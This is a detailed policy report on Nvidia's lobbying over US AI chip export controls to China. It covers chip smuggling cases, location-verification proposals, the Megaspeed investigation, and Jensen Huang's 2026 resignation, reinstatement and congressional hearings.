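Nvidia failed to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the Senate bill and won only after the White House pressed Congress. The company's earlier lobbying may have mattered more, particularly if it helped persuade Sacks and Trump that sales to China were good policy. Part of the act's approach survived in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which protects American orders but does not require exporters to offer the chips to Americans first.

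### Were American buyers short of chips?

The bill's supporters claimed that American companies were waiting months for chips while Nvidia sold to China. Huang had given them evidence on an earnings call in August 2025, when he said "Everything's sold out" and named the H100 and H200. Nvidia later distinguished between chips for sale and cloud computing power for rent, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, and said that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products.

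Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Transformer that since 2022 Nvidia has had more willing customers than chips, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for buyers elsewhere. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risks, added that the H20 is made with the same components and in the same factories as better chips.

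CSIS also published an opposing paper, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, in which the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that there was no chip shortage to solve. He cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that the country had enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell calls the bill protectionism because it would have rationed older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with existing limits. He also expects the paperwork to delay deliveries to everyone.

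Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could meet American demand, sign the certification and sell the rest to China. But the bill could have been costly even without a shortage. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) points out that a Chinese buyer who knows an American can take over the deal at the last minute will offer less for the chips or buy from someone else. Regulators could also second-guess a company's forecast of its backlog after the market had changed.

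Brookings also argues that American companies lacked electricity more than chips. It quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power, not processors. That weakens the claim of an urgent chip shortage, though Microsoft might still have wanted a guaranteed place in the queue for chips once its buildings were ready.

Few American companies would have wanted the H20 itself, so the dispute is about production capacity. Selling H20s that Nvidia had already made did not hurt American buyers. Making more of them would have taken scarce parts from better chips, so the bill's supporters have the better argument on new production. The critics are more convincing about the drafting, because the certification depended on forecasts that an honest company could get wrong.

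### The China hawks and the safety groups

The China hawks in Congress both disagree with Nvidia and distrust it. In July 2025, before Huang travelled to Beijing, Banks and Warren wrote to ask him not to meet companies that worked with China's military or intelligence services. Huang said that China's military would not depend on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, says that keeping the chips from China "isn't about business, it's a national security issue", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*.

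At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring "dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill". He asked Huang whether he now supported the bill. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The $5 million matches Nvidia's total lobbying spending for 2025, which covered much more than the GAIN AI Act.

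On the technology podcast BG2 in September 2025, Huang said that people wear the label "China hawk" as a badge of honour when it is really a "badge of shame", and that there is nothing patriotic about it. Two weeks later, Americans for Responsible Innovation replied in MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that in the Senate, "it's a badge of honor to put the U.S. first".

That group and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have been prominent supporters of the chip bills. Many people who worry about dangerous AI favour chip controls because governments can count and track hardware more easily than software. In Congress, though, the two groups have relied mostly on arguments about American competitiveness and Chinese military power. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its letter on the GAIN AI Act jointly with American Compass, a conservative economic policy group.

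Nvidia portrays such critics as alarmists. In its statements on the GAIN AI Act, it called the earlier AI Diffusion Rule "doomer science fiction" ("doomer" is an insult for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). It also accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan, as Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* reports. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that Nvidia was acting purely from self-interest and that its past denials of chip smuggling were reason to doubt its other claims. The accusation about the Action Plan is weak on chip tracking, because the plan itself called for the government to explore location checks on AI chips.

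MacKenzie also told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to speak up for the bill because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line". He gave no example of Nvidia doing this. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the bill soon afterwards, but all three have alternatives to Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google.

Some people concerned about AI risk think the bills are too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the act would allow "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that smugglers could prepare for these and that only random or short-notice inspections would work. Rehman also thinks the act's deadlines are too long given how fast AI is advancing.

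### How location checks work

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version. One of them was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether an exported AI chip has gone to a forbidden country. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion.

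The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods rather than prescribing a single technology: regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, signals to a server in a known place, and other methods that Commerce may approve.

Signal timing is the most discussed option. A trusted server sends a request to the chip and records how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, to prove which chip answered. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a company has permission to use a chip in Kuala Lumpur and a server there gets a reply in that time, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a round trip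 from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one unless someone steals its key. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or a roundabout cable route can also cause delays. The method therefore needs servers near the world's main data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that this would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, a year. The software update might cost less than $1 million.

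With enough servers, the checks could locate a chip to within about 50 miles, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. That is easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. The checks cannot find a chip that someone has switched off or disconnected, but a missed reply would give investigators a reason to visit. Secure data centres with no outside connection would need audits instead. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Malaysia without the checks detecting it.

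### From "no backdoors" to Fleet Intelligence

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement promising "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued that hidden controls in its chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia days earlier over suspicions that its chips contained such features, so the company had an urgent commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers.

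The objection applies more to an early plan of Foster's than to the bill. He had told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, which would have been a kill switch. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, and its text rules out interpreting it as if it did. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's view that software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors". Even so, foreign customers might distrust any American tracking requirement, however harmless the software, and switch to Huawei.

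The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's technical staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the claim, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral source, but Nvidia's own product supports his account.

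That product is Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It estimates where the chips are from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia at first let customers decide whether to use it and would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

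On 30 November 2026, days after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and three days before his Senate hearing, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The company also said that it would:

- apply the Commerce Department's new remote access rules worldwide, and support a law to put them on a firmer footing;
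- appoint a chief compliance officer reporting to Huang and the board;
- create a national security team staffed by people with government experience;
- accept limits set by Congress on which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many.

The last of these was the greatest change, because a year earlier Nvidia had fought a bill that would have set such limits, and now it expressed confidence in Congress to set them. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) calls the measures a pivot for Huang. He was under heavy pressure, and Congress seemed likely to act whatever he did. Nvidia also had little to lose from the concession by then, because it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there.

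The tracking requirement has limited reach. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips in November 2026, while Nvidia sells millions a year. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country, then relabel them and ship them to China. A rule for neoclouds would not cover a shell company that never rents out computing power.

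### The bills in December 2026

In early December 2026, three chip bills were close to passing as part of the 2027 defence bill. The Senate's draft had included them since July, and congressional leaders later agreed to keep them. Faisal reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. He had not previously signalled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

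The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier draft set the ban at two years, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The bill also covers remote access by Chinese companies. For chips below the ban, including the H200, it would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. That power may be weaker than it looks, because under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling Congress generally needs to pass a law to overturn an executive decision, and the president could veto it.

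The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The original bill gave the department 180 days to do so, and the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives it up to a year. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machinery to China and affect the Dutch company ASML far more than Nvidia.

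The SAFE Act is not in the package. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced it in December 2025, just after the GAIN AI Act failed. It would have required Commerce, for 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those it then allowed into China. That would have blocked the H200, which Trump approved four days after the bill was introduced. The bill has not become law, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would serve part of the same purpose while leaving H200 sales possible.

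Nvidia's position in Congress had weakened considerably since 2025. The White House had lobbied hard against the GAIN AI Act, but by July 2026 it had taken no public position on the three new bills. By then, the bills' supporters had won over the leaders of both chambers. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it.

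## Smuggling, the dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 investigations

Export controls work only if the chips stay out of the places the rules forbid. Through 2025 Nvidia said it had no evidence that chips were being diverted there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was one of its loudest opponents on this point, and the two companies began arguing in public that spring.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

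On 30 April 2025, Anthropic published a defence of the AI Diffusion Rule, two weeks before Commerce dropped it. The company wanted the government to spend more on enforcement and to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle group of countries could order without a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones. Anthropic wrote that smuggling operations had involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some smugglers had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bumps or packed them with live lobsters.

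An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about heavy, sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps, and added, "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Both of Anthropic's examples came from real customs seizures, but the goods were ordinary processors and graphics cards, not AI servers. Although Nvidia was right that nobody smuggles servers in fake baby bumps, its objection has little bearing on air freight with false papers, the method used in most of the known cases.

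The quarrel became personal in June 2025, when Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says about AI, and accused him of thinking that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the accusation an "outrageous lie". In January 2026 Huang said on a podcast that chief executives who ask governments for more regulation are "deeply conflicted". That month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

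Each company stands to gain from the policy it recommends. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, including those later smuggled, and stricter controls shrink its market. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need Nvidia's chips, and fewer exports leave more for American buyers. It also has little Chinese business to lose, since it barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025. But Anthropic also depends partly on Nvidia. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic kept up its criticism afterwards.

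Anthropic also lobbies, and by mid-2026 it was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia was. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports chip export controls among other AI policies. Brad Carson, who helps lead that group, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for the GAIN AI Act. Without independent evidence, neither company's claims about smuggling are very reliable.

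### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from the operations that reporters and investigators happened to uncover. The middle estimate equals 70 percent of the 200,000 advanced chips that Lutnick thought China could make in 2025.

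In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the April curbs on the H20. The report relied on sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade. Chinese dealers were charging about $489,000 for a rack of eight B200s, so $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips. That number over three months is a slower rate than the middle CNAS estimate, though a B200 is much more powerful than most of the chips smuggled in 2024. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, partly because the company supports only authorised products.

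Court cases give firmer numbers for a smaller part of the trade:

- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 older A100 chips to China through a Tampa company that posed as a property business.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that workers in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
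- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, while thousands of dummy servers stood in for them at inspections. Supermicro itself was not a defendant and said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

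If the New York charges are true, one network could account for up to half of the trade the Financial Times described. Nvidia is not accused of a crime in any of these three cases.

Chinese companies can also use American chips remotely, without the chips entering China. Until November 2026 they could generally rent computing power abroad without breaking US law. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Chinese start-up INF Tech had obtained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre this way. Estimates of smuggling leave out such deals, so they understate how much computing power Chinese companies get from American chips.

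### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, broke the law if it moved its chips to China, but not if it rented them to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, as many others did. A Chinese video game company spun it off in 2023, and by October 2025 the New York Times put its purchases of Nvidia's products at $2 billion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites later reports of deals worth $12 billion.

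The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) have published their own chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, under Biden, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records on sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

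Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government says the inquiry is unrelated to espionage, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received little.

Critics accuse Commerce of two failures, one of which concerns its investigators. On 9 November 2026 the New York Times reported that their work had stopped after Nvidia intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) gives the details, most of which come from unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed BIS staff about the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission.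 The staff declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work on the case at the Justice Department's request.

These details are milder than the headlines because Teter did not get his meeting, and regulators often step back when prosecutors take over. The emails still matter because a supplier with a large stake in the case was contacting the investigators and claiming to have their boss's approval. House and Senate Democrats are investigating whether such contacts affected the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

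The other accusation is that Lutnick delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. An interdepartmental committee decides which companies to list, but Commerce chairs it and publishes the listings. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, report a growing belief inside the administration that Lutnick was holding up action. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said publicly that his department and others had agreed on the listing but that Commerce "has the pen". Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

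Commerce says it enforced its rules aggressively. In their joint statement, the two departments credited Commerce with "excellent work" and said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. They also claimed an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden years, without giving the figures. BIS fined Seagate alone $300 million in 2023, so if the claim compares totals, penalties under Trump must have passed $5 billion. The departments did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after the inspection. By 1 December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly charged Megaspeed.

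Jensen Huang also had a possible conflict of interest. He had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in August 2025, and Nvidia had to judge whether Megaspeed was obeying the law. US officials reportedly suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has established this publicly. Jensen Huang says that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

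### The rule on overseas data centres

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports of the relationship. Four days later BIS released a rule on remote access, which critics of the controls' loopholes had wanted for years. Some press accounts misstate its scope and start date. According to the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it took effect on publication, on 19 November, and does the following:

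- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports.
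- Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt from the data-centre requirement.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed, 18 months after Commerce announced its end.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million on the BIS performance measure, totalled across linked data centres. About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach it. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would come to about seven times that. Reviewers will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so companies can still lobby for individual licences.

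The rule's authorship was more unusual than its contents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, Bessent, who heads the Treasury, had complained that Commerce controlled the drafting. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

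*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. It came out four days after Huang left, which fits the view that his influence had been holding it back. Officials probably began drafting it before he left, since it runs to 132 pages and the law firm Wiley calls it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The scandal is therefore more likely to have affected when the rule came out and which department controlled it than to have prompted the rule.

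### Huang's return

Nvidia's board turned down Huang's first offer to come back. On Sunday 22 November, Trump spoke to Huang about returning and publicly urged the company to take him back. The next day, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump would not confirm this, but said he was "represented at the board". Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, reports that Nvidia acknowledged relying on senior officials for its view that Huang posed no security risk. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump also said the attorney general had confirmed that officials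 had found no sign that Huang had broken the law. The Justice Department's investigation of Megaspeed was still open, and Trump told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance.

The president, who can decide Nvidia's export licences, helped choose the company's chief executive, whereas capture theory describes a company steering its regulator. Huang now owes Trump his job, which makes him less free to oppose the president and gives Trump a personal stake in Huang being cleared.

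### The hearings

Huang answered House members' questions in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. When Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked about smuggling, Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

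In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and argued that the systems were too heavy to slip into a backpack. There was some evidence by then, even if he found it unconvincing. In February, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and in May, Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records.

Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed itself are harder to defend. In October 2025 the company said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted products. By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for four months. Huang said at the hearing that it refused because Megaspeed's staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" during inspections. That is a reason for suspicion, though not proof of smuggling, and Nvidia left it out of its public assurances. When Elizabeth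 Warren accused him of lying, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is also worded in terms of belief. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. A company could truthfully say this while selling to smugglers if it had not examined its buyers closely enough to form a belief about them.

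The most serious new allegation came from Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, who said Teter had testified the day before that Commerce gave him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them. According to Kim, Teter also said he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Commerce routinely consults industry, partly through formal advisory committees, so seeing a draft would not by itself be improper. Passing one to the companies it was meant to restrict would be much harder to justify, because they could stock up or restructure before it took effect. Kim's account is second-hand, and much depends on which drafts Teter shared and whether officials had agreed to his sharing them.

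Warren said the committee should also ask why the government had let Huang do what he did (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). During the hearing the committee voted, with no audible opposition, to let Scott subpoena Lutnick if he fails to testify as promised on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the vote because Lutnick had already put off one appearance.

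### Influence or weak enforcement?

In Foreign Affairs in November 2026, Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri blame the failures of the controls on weak capacity and an unclear strategy, and much of the record supports them. The CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is for 2024, when Biden was president and Nvidia spent well under $1 million on lobbying. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smuggling on that scale did not depend on having a commerce secretary friendly to Nvidia, and the later loss of BIS staff can only have made it easier.

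The strategy was also confused. The Justice Department announced Hsu's guilty plea on 8 December 2025, and a prosecutor described the chips in the case as integral to modern military applications. The same day, Trump approved sales of the H200, one of those chips.

Weak capacity explains the Megaspeed case much less well. Investigators had found the company, inspected it and questioned its chief executive by June 2025. Commerce did not then add it to the Entity List, although listing takes far less evidence than a conviction. Prosecutors may have asked Commerce to wait. The White House may also have wanted to avoid provoking Beijing after Trump's truce with Xi in October 2025, when the US suspended a broad extension of the Entity List for a year.

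Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, which limited what it could gain from the delay. But a listing in the autumn of 2025 would have amounted to an official finding against one of its largest customers in the region, just as Huang was asking Trump to approve the H200. That gave Nvidia a motive to seek a delay, and Teter's emails and his reported daily calls with senior officials gave it opportunities to ask for one. No published document shows that Nvidia asked Lutnick to wait, or that he waited for its benefit. The interagency committee's records should show when the other departments backed the listing and what reason, if any, Commerce gave for delaying it.
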